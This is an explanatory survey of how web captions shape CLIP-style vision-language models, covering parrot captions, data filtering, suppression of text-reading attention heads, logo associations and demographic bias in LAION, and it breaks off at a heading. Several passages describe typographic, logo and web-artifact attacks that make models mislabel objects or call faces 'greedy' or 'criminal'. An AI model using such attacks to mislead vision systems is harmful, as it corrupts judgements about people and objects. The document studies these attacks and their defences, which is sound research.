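| Share of caption words printed in the image | 3 million pairs | 12 million pairs |
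|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 13.1 | 31.4 |
| None | 13.2 | 30.2 |
| At least 30% | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| At least 50% | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| At least 80% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| All | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Guessing would give 0.1 percent accuracy. The model trained on pictures containing text that their captions didn't repeat did about as well as the one trained on a random sample, so text in the picture did little harm by itself. Accuracy collapsed when the captions repeated the text. This is expected with a contrastive loss, because a model can match a picture to a caption printed in it just by reading.

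Models trained on parrot captions were good at matching words to images of those words printed on a blank background. Increasing the share of the caption that repeated the printed text did not keep improving this, possibly because captions with a higher share are also shorter. Training on image-caption pairs whose CLIP score fell most when the text was erased from the image produced models that did better on this test. Those pairs had the highest CLIP scores, but the models trained on them were among the worst at recognising objects (0.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet for the most extreme subset).

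The subsets differ in their pictures as well as in repetition and caption length. A picture that contains every word of its caption is likely to be a title card or a slogan, and such pictures don't show many of ImageNet's animals and tools. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the pictures, and measuring how much would require a test that kept the pictures and changed the text.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, came closer to such a test. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs, added pairs of one type at a time, and trained for the same number of steps each time. They then measured how accuracy on ten ImageNet classes changed as they added more, expressed as a slope per million pairs:

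| Added pairs | Slope |
|---|---|
| Photograph that fits the caption, no text | +0.23 |
| The same, with an unrelated caption printed on it | +0.24 |
| The same, with its own caption printed on it | +0.27 |
| Unrelated picture with the caption printed on it | −0.89 |
| Unrelated picture, no text | −0.80 |

Printing a caption on a photograph it already described did no harm, but a pair became as harmful as an ordinary mislabelled one when the caption was printed on an unrelated picture. Repetition therefore seems to damage training when reading the printed text is the only way to match the image to its caption. A caption that repeats "vintage" from a wine bottle's label can still teach a model what wine bottles look like.

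The unrelated pictures in this experiment showed things that contradicted the caption. A real book cover may show nothing in particular, so the experiment could exaggerate the damage that covers do.

Maini and colleagues also sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 20.7 percent, printed text was the only thing in the picture that matched the caption. In another 19.1 percent, both the text and the rest of the picture matched it. If the sample is typical, about half of the pairs with repeated words are harmless.

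### When reading is a wanted skill

Models also learn something useful from parrot captions. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can match images with text, write captions and answer questions, on subsets of 3 million pairs. They then fine-tuned each version and had it caption pictures from TextCaps, which requires reading words in the picture, and COCO, a set of everyday photographs that mostly doesn't. The captioning scores below use CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The last column is accuracy on TextVQA's questions about words in photographs.

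| Training pairs | TextCaps | COCO | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 53.7 | 115.6 | 15.4 |
| Images without text | 41.5 | 116.2 | 13.7 |
| Images with text, no words repeated in the caption | 44.6 | 116.3 | 14.0 |
| Images with text, any caption | 92.1 | 108.9 | 19.1 |
| At least 30% of caption words repeated | 96.9 | 104.9 | 19.3 |
| All caption words repeated | 91.3 | 101.2 | 18.5 |

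Training only on images with text raised the TextCaps score by 38 points over the random sample and lowered the COCO score by about 7. Images with text barely helped the model learn to read when their captions repeated none of that text. At this scale, then, BLIP learned to read from captions that repeated the printed words. Fan and colleagues' image-only encoders learned to read without captions, but they trained on far more images.

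The languages CLIP can read also fit this explanation. Goh and colleagues found that it could tell Arabic, Chinese and Japanese script apart, but they found no case in which it connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It did respond to a few foreign words in the Latin alphabet, such as "Merci" and "Danke". OpenAI had filtered the training text to English, so reading a word in a non-Latin script would rarely have helped CLIP match a picture to its caption. Pictures with foreign writing may also have been scarce in the training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

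A model should use the text printed in an image when it helps answer the user's question. The title on a book cover is the best evidence of which book it is, and the wording on a road sign conveys the sign's meaning. The word "taxi" on a sticky note is not evidence that the clock beside it is a taxi, but it is the answer if the user asks what is written on the note. A single fixed embedding of the picture has to serve both questions. Zero-shot classification makes this problem worse when the list of labels includes "apple" and "iPod" but has no entry for an apple with a note on it.

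One remedy is to tell the encoder what to look for. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image and can represent either the picture or the words in it. Instructing it to ignore the text made it harder to fool with misleading stickers. This approach requires a new kind of encoder, whereas most other remedies keep CLIP as it is and change the training data.

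### Removing pairs before training

The bluntest remedy is to drop every image that contains text. With 12 million LAION pairs, this raised the ImageNet accuracy of Lin and colleagues' ViT-B model from 31.4 to 37.0 percent, and its average over DataComp's 38 tests from 35.1 to 36.4. With 3 million pairs, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.1 points for LAION but by only 0.9 for CC12M, where captions repeat fewer printed words. These comparisons slightly overstate the benefit because the team kept the number of pairs equal, whereas filtering a fixed collection this way removes more than half of LAION. Dropping these images also makes a model worse at reading text, as the BLIP results show.

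Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring) to keep the images that are still useful without their text. It works in three steps:

1. A text detector finds the areas that contain writing, without transcribing them, and the software paints each area in the average colour of its surroundings.
2. CLIP scores the masked image against the original caption.
3. The software drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores, or those below a fixed threshold.

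The new model then trains on the original, unmasked images of the pairs that remain. Maini and colleagues compared T-MARS with keeping the highest CLIP scores and with an earlier filter that drops an image if its text shares five consecutive characters with the caption. That filter has to transcribe the text, which takes about ten times as much computing as masking it. Every model below saw the same number of training examples as its pool contained, so a smaller selection simply meant more repeats. Scores are in percent, for ViT-B/32 on LAION and for DataComp's standard set-up:

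| Filter | ImageNet, 64 million LAION pairs | ImageNet, 128 million DataComp pairs | DataComp average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 17.6 | 25.8 |
| Highest CLIP scores | 20.1 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Drop if text matches caption | 23.1 | 29.4 | 34.3 |
| T-MARS | 25.8 | 33.0 | 36.1 |

Filtering LAION by CLIP score did not help, presumably because the dataset's builders had already done so. The scores became useful once the text in the images was hidden.

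Among the 500 pairs sorted by hand, T-MARS dropped 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched the caption, but it also made many mistakes. It kept only 46 of the 96 in which both text and picture matched, though the text-matching filter kept just 21. It also dropped 76 of the 234 pairs that matched visually and had no text, because CLIP gave them low scores. Removing the pairs that can only be matched by reading also removes those that train reading most directly, a loss that the ImageNet gains don't measure.

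Lin and colleagues built a much larger filtered set. They removed all LAION images in which DeepSolo found text, kept pairs with high scores for caption match and visual appeal, and removed near-duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on these gave an average similarity of 0.163 between a word and a picture of that word on a blank background, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B. On ImageNet, the model trained on the filtered set scored 52.6 percent, well below OpenAI's 63.3 and OpenCLIP's 66.6. Those models had 400 million and 2 billion training pairs, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from removing text. The filtered set did produce a better model than DataComp's unfiltered pool of 1.28 billion pairs, which led to a score of 45.9.

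Similarity to printed words may be a poor guide to how easily a label misleads a model. The unfiltered DataComp model scored 0.338 on that measure, higher than OpenAI's CLIP. Yet when Westerhoff and colleagues used handwritten notes to test a model trained on the same unfiltered pool, it chose the right object 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 34 to 40 percent for the three OpenAI CLIP models in their main comparison.

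Their tests also show that filtering has a large effect. With the same architecture and the original DataComp pool, accuracy on images with a misleading note was 88.7 percent without filtering and 71.2 percent when OpenAI's CLIP had selected the pairs. Two filters based on ImageNet's categories gave 91.0 and 91.8 percent. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of pairs affects how easily printed words mislead a model, though it doesn't show that captions repeating those words are the cause. A model that learned less may also resist misleading labels partly because it reads poorly.

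Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*. Curating the training data had minimal effect on how often their attacks succeeded. The attacks used text and graphics of the kind found in web images, and they fooled models more often than earlier typographic attacks did. Perhaps filtering protects a model against a word on a sticky note but not against an attack designed to exploit what the model learned from the web.

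### Suppressing the reading parts of a trained model

Another approach alters the trained encoder instead of the captions. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and in each layer several components called attention heads gather information from the patches. Liu, Ye and colleagues pasted words onto 1,280 unlabelled images and measured how strongly each head in the last fifth of the layers depended on the patches with writing. They then stopped the most text-dependent heads from passing information from any patch to the token that summarises the image. Finding the heads took less than a minute on one graphics processor, and the model needed no further training.

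In ViT-H/14, one of the larger CLIP models, this raised accuracy on photographs with misleading text from 56.6 to 79.1 percent. The share of answers that named the printed word fell from 36.9 to 9.5 percent. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by less than one percentage point.

The success of this method suggests that captions gave CLIP two fairly separate skills, reading words and recognizing objects. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (November 2026) trained a small network to break each head's output into simpler components. They found some heads that respond mainly to written words and others that respond mainly to objects. Many heads fall in between, and the team did not suppress those. A refined version of the method suppresses a reading head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output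 on images without text, which almost eliminates the loss in performance on ordinary images.

The benefit to chatbots has been small so far. Many of them have no summary token and pass all the patches to the language model, so Liu, Ye and colleagues had to switch off the reading heads completely. Across seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, accuracy on questions with distracting text rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points.

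## Brand logos and the associations they pick up

Nike's swoosh contains no words, so a model has to learn what it stands for from the text that accompanies pictures of it. Companies put their logos on shoes, shop fronts, web pages and advertisements, and the text accompanying pictures of these often names the company. CLIP-like models therefore recognise many brands. They also link some logos with words that have no obvious connection to the company, such as "greedy", but it is much less clear that captions cause those links.

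### Why captions name brands

WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2025), which defines HTML, requires the alt text of a logo that represents a company to contain the company's name and forbids the word "logo". Page authors should leave the alt text empty if the name already appears next to the logo, and should describe the logo's appearance only when the page discusses the logo itself. Since images with empty alt text never become training pairs, authors who follow these rules mostly supply logos captioned with the company's name.

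Shops, which write alt text with search rankings in mind, supply many more brand names. Buschek and Thorp counted 140 million LAION-5B pairs from Shopify, which hosts online shops, and nearly 155 million from Pinterest in *Models All The Way Down*. One LAION caption, "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", gives the sunglasses' shape and brand but not their colour.

Brand names are especially useful for matching images to captions because each one is rare. Suppose that one caption in 100,000 names a certain brand, but half the captions of pictures showing its logo do. For a picture with the logo and a caption with the name, the ideal score is then

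$$\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.00001}\approx 15.6\text{ bits}$$

That is more than the 15 bits needed to pick the right caption from a CLIP batch. With these invented numbers, there is a 72 percent chance that no other caption in the batch names the brand. In that case, the model can find the match just by recognising the logo.

### Matching logos for retailers

Logo recognition has obvious commercial uses, such as choosing advertisements to suit a page and finding trademark infringements. Hubenthal and Kumar (2023), in *Image-Text Pre-Training for Logo Recognition*, tested whether training on image-text pairs helps. Their system, built at Amazon, cuts a logo out of a picture and looks for the closest match in a gallery of known logos. They took three versions of the same network with different earlier training, fine-tuned each on logo pictures, and tested them on brands that the fine-tuning had not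 included. These are the percentages of logos matched correctly:

| Earlier training | All logos | Logos that are mostly text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 97.9 | 99.3 |
| 20 million product pictures with titles | 97.6 | 98.9 |
| ImageNet, with category labels | 95.2 | 97.9 |

Training on CLIP's image-caption pairs cut logo-recognition errors by more than half compared with training on ImageNet. Training on product titles did nearly as well with a twentieth as many pairs. Hubenthal and Kumar suggest that captions naming a brand teach the encoder to read the name in the logo, which is consistent with the effect of parrot captions elsewhere. But ImageNet is much smaller and its photographs contain little text, so differences in the images may account for part of the gain.

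Captions also give a model little reason to distinguish a symbol from a word. Under the HTML standard, the alt text for the swoosh is "Nike", and so is the alt text for a picture of the word "Nike". This may be why chatbots claim to see brand names in logos that contain no text. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this mistake. OpenAI's o3 avoided it for only 47 percent of wordless logos, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 46 percent, Qwen3-VL for 44 percent and LLaVA-1.6 for 34 percent. All four read at least 99.5 percent of text-only logos correctly. Telling the models to extract only text they could see did not solve the problem.

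Li and colleagues then examined the component of LLaVA that passes image features to the language model. Setting 32 of its output dimensions to zero reduced the false reports by 29.6 percentage points and lowered accuracy on text logos by only 3.2. Zeroing random dimensions changed almost nothing. This locates the mistake within the model, but it doesn't identify the training data responsible, and LLaVA and the other models had a lot more training after their encoders learned from captions.

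Knowing a brand can even keep a model from seeing its logo accurately. The caption "Adidas" is correct however many stripes the logo has, and when Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe logo in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, leading models failed to notice it.

### Logos that change unrelated answers

A shop that uses a model to search for Adidas shoes wants it to connect the logo with the name, but presumably doesn't want the logo to affect what the model concludes about the wearer. To look for such effects, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (*SLANT*, 2024) first built a bank of about 87,000 logo images. They used CLIP to compare the pictures in CC12M with descriptions of logos and kept the 1 percent that matched best. When they checked a sample of 200 by hand, 2 percent were not logos.

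They then added logos to photographs and measured how often a model gave a particular label, such as "traffic light". For each label, they kept the 50 logos that most often produced that label and removed by hand any that showed the object itself. If a logo contained a drawing of a traffic light, the label "traffic light" wouldn't be a mistake.

The labels for judging people were pairs of opposites suggested by GPT-4, such as "greedy" and "generous" or "criminal" and "innocent". The face photographs came from two public datasets, FairFace and UTKFace. As the number of added logos rose from none to four, the average rate of negative answers approached 100 percent for both OpenAI's CLIP model and one trained on LAION. A single logo increased the rate for "greedy" by 40 percent and for "cruel" by almost 60 percent, which took "cruel" close to 100. The logos included generic symbols and company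 brands, such as Adidas's, the example given for "greedy". Logos that were effective against LLaVA's vision encoder also made LLaVA choose the negative word more often, so the language model did not fully correct the encoder's error.

The team also tested four ImageNet categories: traffic light, iPod, starfish and parachute. Adding the selected logos substantially lowered CLIP's accuracy across the whole benchmark. Precision, the share of images given a label that really show that object, fell even more. In some cases it fell almost to zero because so many other images received the label. Some logos also made CLIP-based classifiers of hateful memes less accurate.

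These effects are large, but they come from a search for the worst cases. Fifty logos are about 0.06 percent of the bank, and logos chosen at random from it had no significant effect on any of the tasks. The results show that harmful associations exist and that anyone can find them, but most brands' logos probably don't lead CLIP to associate people with greed.

The measure also exaggerates how strong an association is. The model has to choose one of two adjectives for a face that justifies neither, so a very small change in similarity can reverse the answer. If it reverses for every photograph, the rate is 100 percent, even if the logo barely moved the embedding. A logo can also produce "greedy" by making the picture less similar to "generous", without making it more similar to "greedy".

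Qraitem and colleagues tried two remedies that need no retraining. One averages the model's answers over ten crops of the picture, most of which leave out a logo in the corner. The other uses a detector to find logos and black them out. Cropping generally worked better for ImageNet's objects and for LLaVA, while the two worked about equally well for CLIP's judgements of people. Both helped, but in some cases a significant gap remained. Blacking out logos would defeat the purpose of a system meant to recognise products.

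### How much of this comes from captions?

Qraitem and colleagues attribute these errors to logos and concepts occurring together in the training data. In their 2025 follow-up, they also blame captions that repeat what is visible instead of describing what matters, and they find that different models share many associations. Neither study traces an association to particular captions.

Models share associations, which suggests a common cause, but that cause may not be the captions of logos. Several of the logos linked with "traffic light" are similar in colour to one. The logo of an education programme for migrants, for example, contains red, green and blue. When it was in the picture, CLIP labelled a parking meter as a traffic light. Any model that relies on colour could learn to make this mistake from ordinary, accurate captions of traffic lights, so removing the programme's name from every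 caption on the web would probably not prevent it.

Apple's logo, which appeared repeatedly among those linked with "iPod", is a better candidate for an association learned from captions. CLIP could have learned the link from captioned photographs of iPods that show the logo, or from captions that mention both "Apple" and "iPod". The association isn't unreasonable, but it causes a mistake when the picture shows something else and the logo leads CLIP to label it "iPod".

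"Greedy" is harder to explain. A company has no reason to write the word beside its own logo, though a critic might, and LAION may contain enough such captions for CLIP to learn the association. Or perhaps no caption connects the two, and a search through 87,000 images will always find some that CLIP matches more closely with one rare adjective than another.

Chatbots have a further source of associations. *LLM unbranding* (2026) deals with language models that produce brand names and descriptions of a brand's distinctive look without being shown a picture. When Li and colleagues report that models connect Louis Vuitton with luxury and McDonald's with affordability, the language model may well have supplied the connection. (They give these as examples and don't measure how often they occur.)

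### The missing experiment

A cheap first step would be to count words in LAION's public captions. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses a suitable measure, pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of captions that contain both words, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares that contain each word. The measure is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. The paper compares CLIP's accuracy on concept pairs with high and low values. Researchers could calculate the measure for brand names and adjectives, then check whether the brands that appear with "greedy" unusually often are the ones whose logos produce that answer. This test would miss captions that accompany a logo without naming the brand, and it would show only a correlation.

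Researchers could also trace a mistake back to the training data. *TRAK* (2023) describes a method for finding the training examples that lead CLIP to associate a particular image with a particular caption. Researchers could apply it to a face with a logo and the caption "a greedy person" to list the training pairs that may have caused the association. Retraining without those pairs would then show whether they did.

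The most convincing test would keep the pictures and change only the text. One CLIP model would train on the original captions and another on the same captions with every brand name replaced by a general term, so that "Adidas running shoe" becomes "sports running shoe". An association that depends on the brand's name should weaken or disappear in the second model, while one based on colour should remain. A third model could train with two brands' names swapped, but only in the captions of pictures that show their logos. If the association depends on the name, it should move to the other logo. Testing the effect of captions that link a logo directly to an adjective, without naming the brand, would require a separate run with those adjectives removed.

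Nobody appears to have published this experiment, though several papers come close. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) trains CLIP on images and captions with artificial, easily recognised information added to both, which is much like inventing a logo and its brand name. *Less is More* (2023) retrains CLIP after either filtering out images that contain text or blurring the text. This addresses logos made of words, but not wordless ones such as the Nike swoosh.

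The closest test on the caption side is by Nebbia and Kovashka (2023), in *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining*. They removed the names of people, places, organisations and other particular things from captions, or replaced them with categories, so that "Class 319/4" became "train". They trained a small model on each version and measured how well it connected words with the right parts of a picture, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

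| Captions | Wikipedia | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| Names removed | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| Names replaced using a database | 38.9 | 40.6 |
| Names replaced by a language model | 37.9 | 40.3 |

The differences are tiny, and Nebbia and Kovashka conclude that the models largely ignored names. If that held for CLIP, captions that name brands would matter much less than the arithmetic above suggests. But the test covered 80 everyday object types and no logos, and training used batches of only nine pairs. Picking one caption out of nine takes about 3.2 bits, which an ordinary word like "train" can often supply. A rare name helps far more in CLIP's training, where the model has to pick one caption out of 32,768.

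## Demographics: which people captions describe, and how

People who caption photographs of other people mention race, gender or disability mainly when it departs from what they assume is normal. Many would write "female firefighter", but few would write "male firefighter", and hardly anyone mentions that the person in a photograph can walk. Linguists call this markedness. The named form, such as "lioness", is marked, and the assumed form, such as "lion", is unmarked.

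### "A photo of a person"

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP had learned this habit. They used 86,744 face photographs from FairFace, a dataset with nearly equal numbers of people from seven racial or ethnic groups. For each face, one of OpenAI's CLIP models ranked "a photo of a person" against labels that name a trait, such as "a photo of a Black person". They tested race, gender and age labels separately, and counted a face as unmarked if the model ranked the plain label first.

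| Competing labels | Group | Plain label came first |
|---|---|---|
| Race | White | 47.9% |
| Race | Middle Eastern | under 17% |
| Race | Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian | 5% or less |
| Gender | Men | 26.7% |
| Gender | Women | 15.2% |
| Age | 30 to 39 | 57.9% |
| Age | Over 70 | 6.7% |
| Age | Under 10 | under 1% |

The effects of race and gender combine. At every age, White men were described without mention of race at least 40 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for Black women.

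Two causes could produce this pattern. Caption writers may leave White people's race unsaid, as the theory of markedness predicts. White people may also be more common in the training pictures, and a label's ideal contrastive score depends on how common the named group is. Suppose that captions named race equally often for everyone, and that 60 percent of the people pictured were White and 5 percent were Southeast Asian. The correct race label would score higher than the label without race by $\log_2(1/0.6)\approx0.7$ bits for a White face and by $\log_2(1/0.05)\approx4.3$ bits for a Southeast Asian one. An imperfect model could easily fail to reproduce a difference of 0.7 bits, so we can't determine from this test how much each cause contributes.

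The weakness does seem to lie in the match with the word rather than in what the encoder detects. When Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's output, it got race right for 93.4 percent of White faces and 92.8 percent of the others. With zero-shot classification, which relies on text labels, accuracy was 91.3 percent for the others but only 58.3 percent for White faces. (It may not help that "white" in a caption so often describes a shirt or a wall.)

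Later work found the same default. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that CLIP matched 33 to 54 percent of White faces to the plain label, depending on the dataset. Image generators that use CLIP's text encoder have a similar default. According to the review in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), when Stable Diffusion is given the prompt "a person", its images most resemble light-skinned Western men.

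If captions mention age mostly for children and older people, those captions should be easier to match with their pictures. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports results consistent with this. CLIP ranked the correct caption among its top ten choices for 74.0 percent of photographs showing a baby or child. Young people and adults were the most common groups in the test but had the worst results, up to 18.1 percentage points behind the best group.

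### Should alt text state these traits?

People who write alt text for accessibility have argued about whether to mention demographic traits, for reasons unrelated to model training. A sighted visitor can see roughly what the people in a photograph look like. A blind visitor whose alt text just reads "two people talking" gets less information, and may assume the people belong to whichever group is usually treated as the default. But the writer often has to guess at these traits. A wrong guess about gender misdescribes a real person, and even a correct one can make a trait seem more important than it is.

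For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender, so they could speak both as readers of descriptions and as people being described. The paper discusses when race, gender and disability matter to a reader and how to describe them more carefully. Bennett and colleagues also warn that descriptions could amplify the biases of the people and software that write them.

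Organisations have settled the question in different ways. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) compares Facebook's policies on identity terms in automated alt text with the practice of museums, where staff write descriptions by hand, and finds no easy solution. A museum can look up who sat for a portrait, but software that captions photographs users upload usually can't look up who is in them.

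A policy of mentioning race when it is relevant may serve each reader well, but writers judge relevance against their own idea of normal. Over millions of training captions, the policy therefore reproduces markedness, with race named mostly for people the writers see as departing from that norm. Naming everyone's race would remove the imbalance but require many guesses. If captions never named race, a model would have no direct link between faces and racial terms, though it could still learn indirect ones from names, places and clothes.

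### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

To find out which people appear with which words, researchers need to know who is in the pictures, but captions often leave that out. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the pictures by machine. An object detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people in the dataset. The team dropped boxes with a side under 30 pixels as too small to judge, leaving 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

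To label gender, three multimodal models sorted a sample of 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The team then fine-tuned a SigLIP classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used it to label every box. The method for race or ethnicity was similar, except that the team first searched for captions containing words, such as country names, linked with each of seven groups. The race classifier was therefore trained on people whose captions already contained clues to their origin.

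Two people checked 648 of the images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the race classifier agreed with them at 0.638, and they agreed with each other at 0.654. The classifier therefore has little room to improve, but the low agreement between the two people also shows how subjective these labels are. For gender, the classifier never confused women with men, although it sometimes guessed from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

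About 42 percent of the boxes show men and 35 percent show women. About 28 percent show White people, four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group, while more than half have no clear race label. Girrbach and colleagues think CLIP treats men as the default because more of the boxes show men. The cause would then be how often men appear rather than how captions describe them, though a gap of seven percentage points seems small to have that effect.

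### Crime words and sentiment

The team then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the whole dataset:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{share of images with a crime word in the caption}}{\text{share of all images}}-1$$

They left out images with mixed or unclear labels. If men were 55 percent of the remaining images, for instance, and 86 percent of those with crime words, $\Delta$ would be about 0.57, or 57 percent more than expected. That is the figure they found for men. By race or ethnicity, the results were:

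| Group | Compared with expectation |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These differences are large, but a crime word in a caption doesn't mean the caption accuses the person pictured. The list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "suspect", which could also accompany a photograph of a police officer or a lawyer, and "battery", which could accompany a photograph of someone holding a phone.

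The pictures probably differ between groups, as well as the text. Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe each person marked with a bounding box. Crime words were rare in these descriptions, at 0.1 to 0.3 percent, but they were nearly three times as common for men as for women, and twice as common for people labelled Middle Eastern as for people labelled White. Pictures of armed conflict could explain some of this, but so could bias in the model that wrote the descriptions, and the team couldn't separate the two.

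A standard word-scoring tool rated the sentiment of the original captions. Among non-neutral captions, 33 percent of those for men and 21 percent of those for women were negative. The negative share was highest for people labelled Middle Eastern, at 40 percent, and their captions also had the lowest average score (0.03, against about 0.11 for White and Southeast Asian people).

Captions don't necessarily treat women better, since a cheerful tone evidently doesn't make a caption harmless. A hate speech detector gave high scores to captions of women more often than to captions of men, and many of the highest scores went to sexual material. The detector's training had focused on hatred of women and immigrants, which might exaggerate the gap.

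### An early test with a different result

OpenAI tested CLIP for similar associations soon after releasing it. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had the model label 10,000 FairFace photographs. The possible labels were each combination of race and gender, plus "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person" and four animal labels. CLIP assigned crime labels to 16.5 percent of men and 9.8 percent of women, which is consistent with the captions in LAION.

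The study's results for race don't match those of Girrbach and colleagues, who cite it as agreeing with theirs. White faces received the most crime labels (24.9 percent), followed by Indian (24.4), Middle Eastern (19.7) and Black faces (16.4). OpenAI's unpublished training captions may have differed from LAION's.

Markedness could also be responsible. In zero-shot classification, CLIP picks the label that best matches the image. If it matches White faces only weakly with the word "white", a label such as "criminal" can more easily score highest. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this, but they did find that adding one label can reduce how often CLIP picks others. CLIP gave people under 20 crime and animal labels especially often, and adding "child" to the list sharply reduced the number.

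CLIP assigned animal labels to 14.4 percent of Black faces and to less than 8 percent of faces in every other group.

### Counting pronouns

*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) begins to test whether the captions a model trains on predict the associations it learns. It uses So-B-IT, a list of 374 words about subjects such as crime, health, religion and occupation that could do harm if a model linked them with one group. For a few occupations on which CLIP showed a strong gender bias, the team found LAION-400M captions that contained both the occupation and a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 69.0 percent of 18,742 captions with "nurse" and in 25.8 percent of 11,939 with "ceo".

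The captions and the model are skewed in the same direction, but seven occupations are too few to measure how closely they agree. Captions with pronouns are also unusual, since most alt text is too short to need one. Pronouns also can't explain associations that involve race. When Hamidieh and colleagues used an OpenCLIP model to search FairFace photographs for "a homemaker", more than half of the 100 closest matches were Indian women.

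### Measuring transfer, step by step

Girrbach and colleagues had gender labels for the pictures, so they could run this comparison on thousands of words. Their main list contains social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", 2,261 of which appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions.

The first step measures the data. For each word $c$, they collected the images whose captions contain it and kept those showing only women or only men. The dataset's bias is the share showing women:

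$$b(c)=\frac{n_F(c)}{n_F(c)+n_M(c)}$$

The second step measures a CLIP model trained on that data. They embedded the word and compared it with a set of women's pictures $F$ and a set of men's pictures $M$:

$$d(c)=\frac{\bar s_F(c)-\bar s_M(c)}{\operatorname{sd}(c)}$$

Here $\bar s_F(c)$ and $\bar s_M(c)$ are the word's average cosine similarities to the pictures of women ($F$) and the pictures of men ($M$), and $\operatorname{sd}(c)$ is the standard deviation of its similarities to all the pictures in both sets. The pictures are the same for every word and needn't show anyone doing the job. A negative value means the word is closer to pictures of men in general than to pictures of women.

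Take "beekeeper", with invented numbers. Suppose 2,000 images captioned with the word show people of only one gender, 500 of them women and 1,500 men. Then $b=500/2000=0.25$. Now suppose that the word's similarities to three pictures of women are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, and its similarities to three pictures of men are 0.23, 0.25 and 0.27. The averages are 0.22 and 0.25, and the standard deviation of all six numbers is about 0.022. This gives

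$$d=\frac{0.22-0.25}{0.022}\approx-1.4$$

The third step plots every word as a point, with "beekeeper" at (0.25, −1.4), and draws the straight line that fits best. The measure of fit is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c\left(d(c)-\hat d(c)\right)^2}{\sum_c\left(d(c)-\bar d\right)^2}$$

where $\hat d(c)$ is the line's prediction for a word and $\bar d$ is the average over all words. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average.

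For CLIP, $R^2$ was 0.71 when $F$ and $M$ came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other datasets. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. To test two versions of Stable Diffusion, the team generated 100 pictures for each word and used the share showing women in place of $d$. $R^2$ was 0.64 and 0.63, even though these models had trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B rather than on the dataset that supplied the counts.

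The contrastive loss should produce a link like this. If most pictures captioned "beekeeper" show men, a man's presence helps to predict the word, just as snow helps to predict "skiing". The link should be curved, though, because the ideal score depends on the logarithm of the ratio of men to women, which changes fastest when nearly everyone is of one gender. Girrbach and colleagues found that CLIP's bias grows faster than a straight line for the most male-dominated words, but fitting a curve raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

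### What the fit leaves open

Girrbach and colleagues report that 60 to 70 percent of the models' gender bias can be predicted from the data. This figure, an $R^2$, measures how well the data predict differences between words. It would stay the same if a model moved every word the same distance toward men. Some shift like this may be occurring, because words that appear equally often with women and men in the data tend to lean male in CLIP. In Stable Diffusion, many words that appear mostly with women still produce mostly pictures of men.

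The result is also a correlation. Nobody retrained a model with different captions, and the dataset measure reflects both the captions' wording and the pictures' content.

The labels could inflate the correlation too. They come from a SigLIP model, a close relative of CLIP, and both may rely on the same cues. If the classifier labels a mostly hidden builder as male because of a hard hat, and CLIP also associates hard hats with men, the two measures will agree partly because of a shared mistake. The labels record how people look to others and include only two genders, so the test can't measure associations with non-binary people.

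The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions contained the words together with pictures of people who aren't White. The fit was also poor for crime words alone. Of the 59 words tested, all except "felony" leaned male in both the data and the model, but the strength of a word's lean in the data was only weakly related to its strength in CLIP. The figures for Middle Eastern and Black people therefore describe the captions, and this study doesn't show how much of that pattern reaches a model.

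### Rebalancing the data before training

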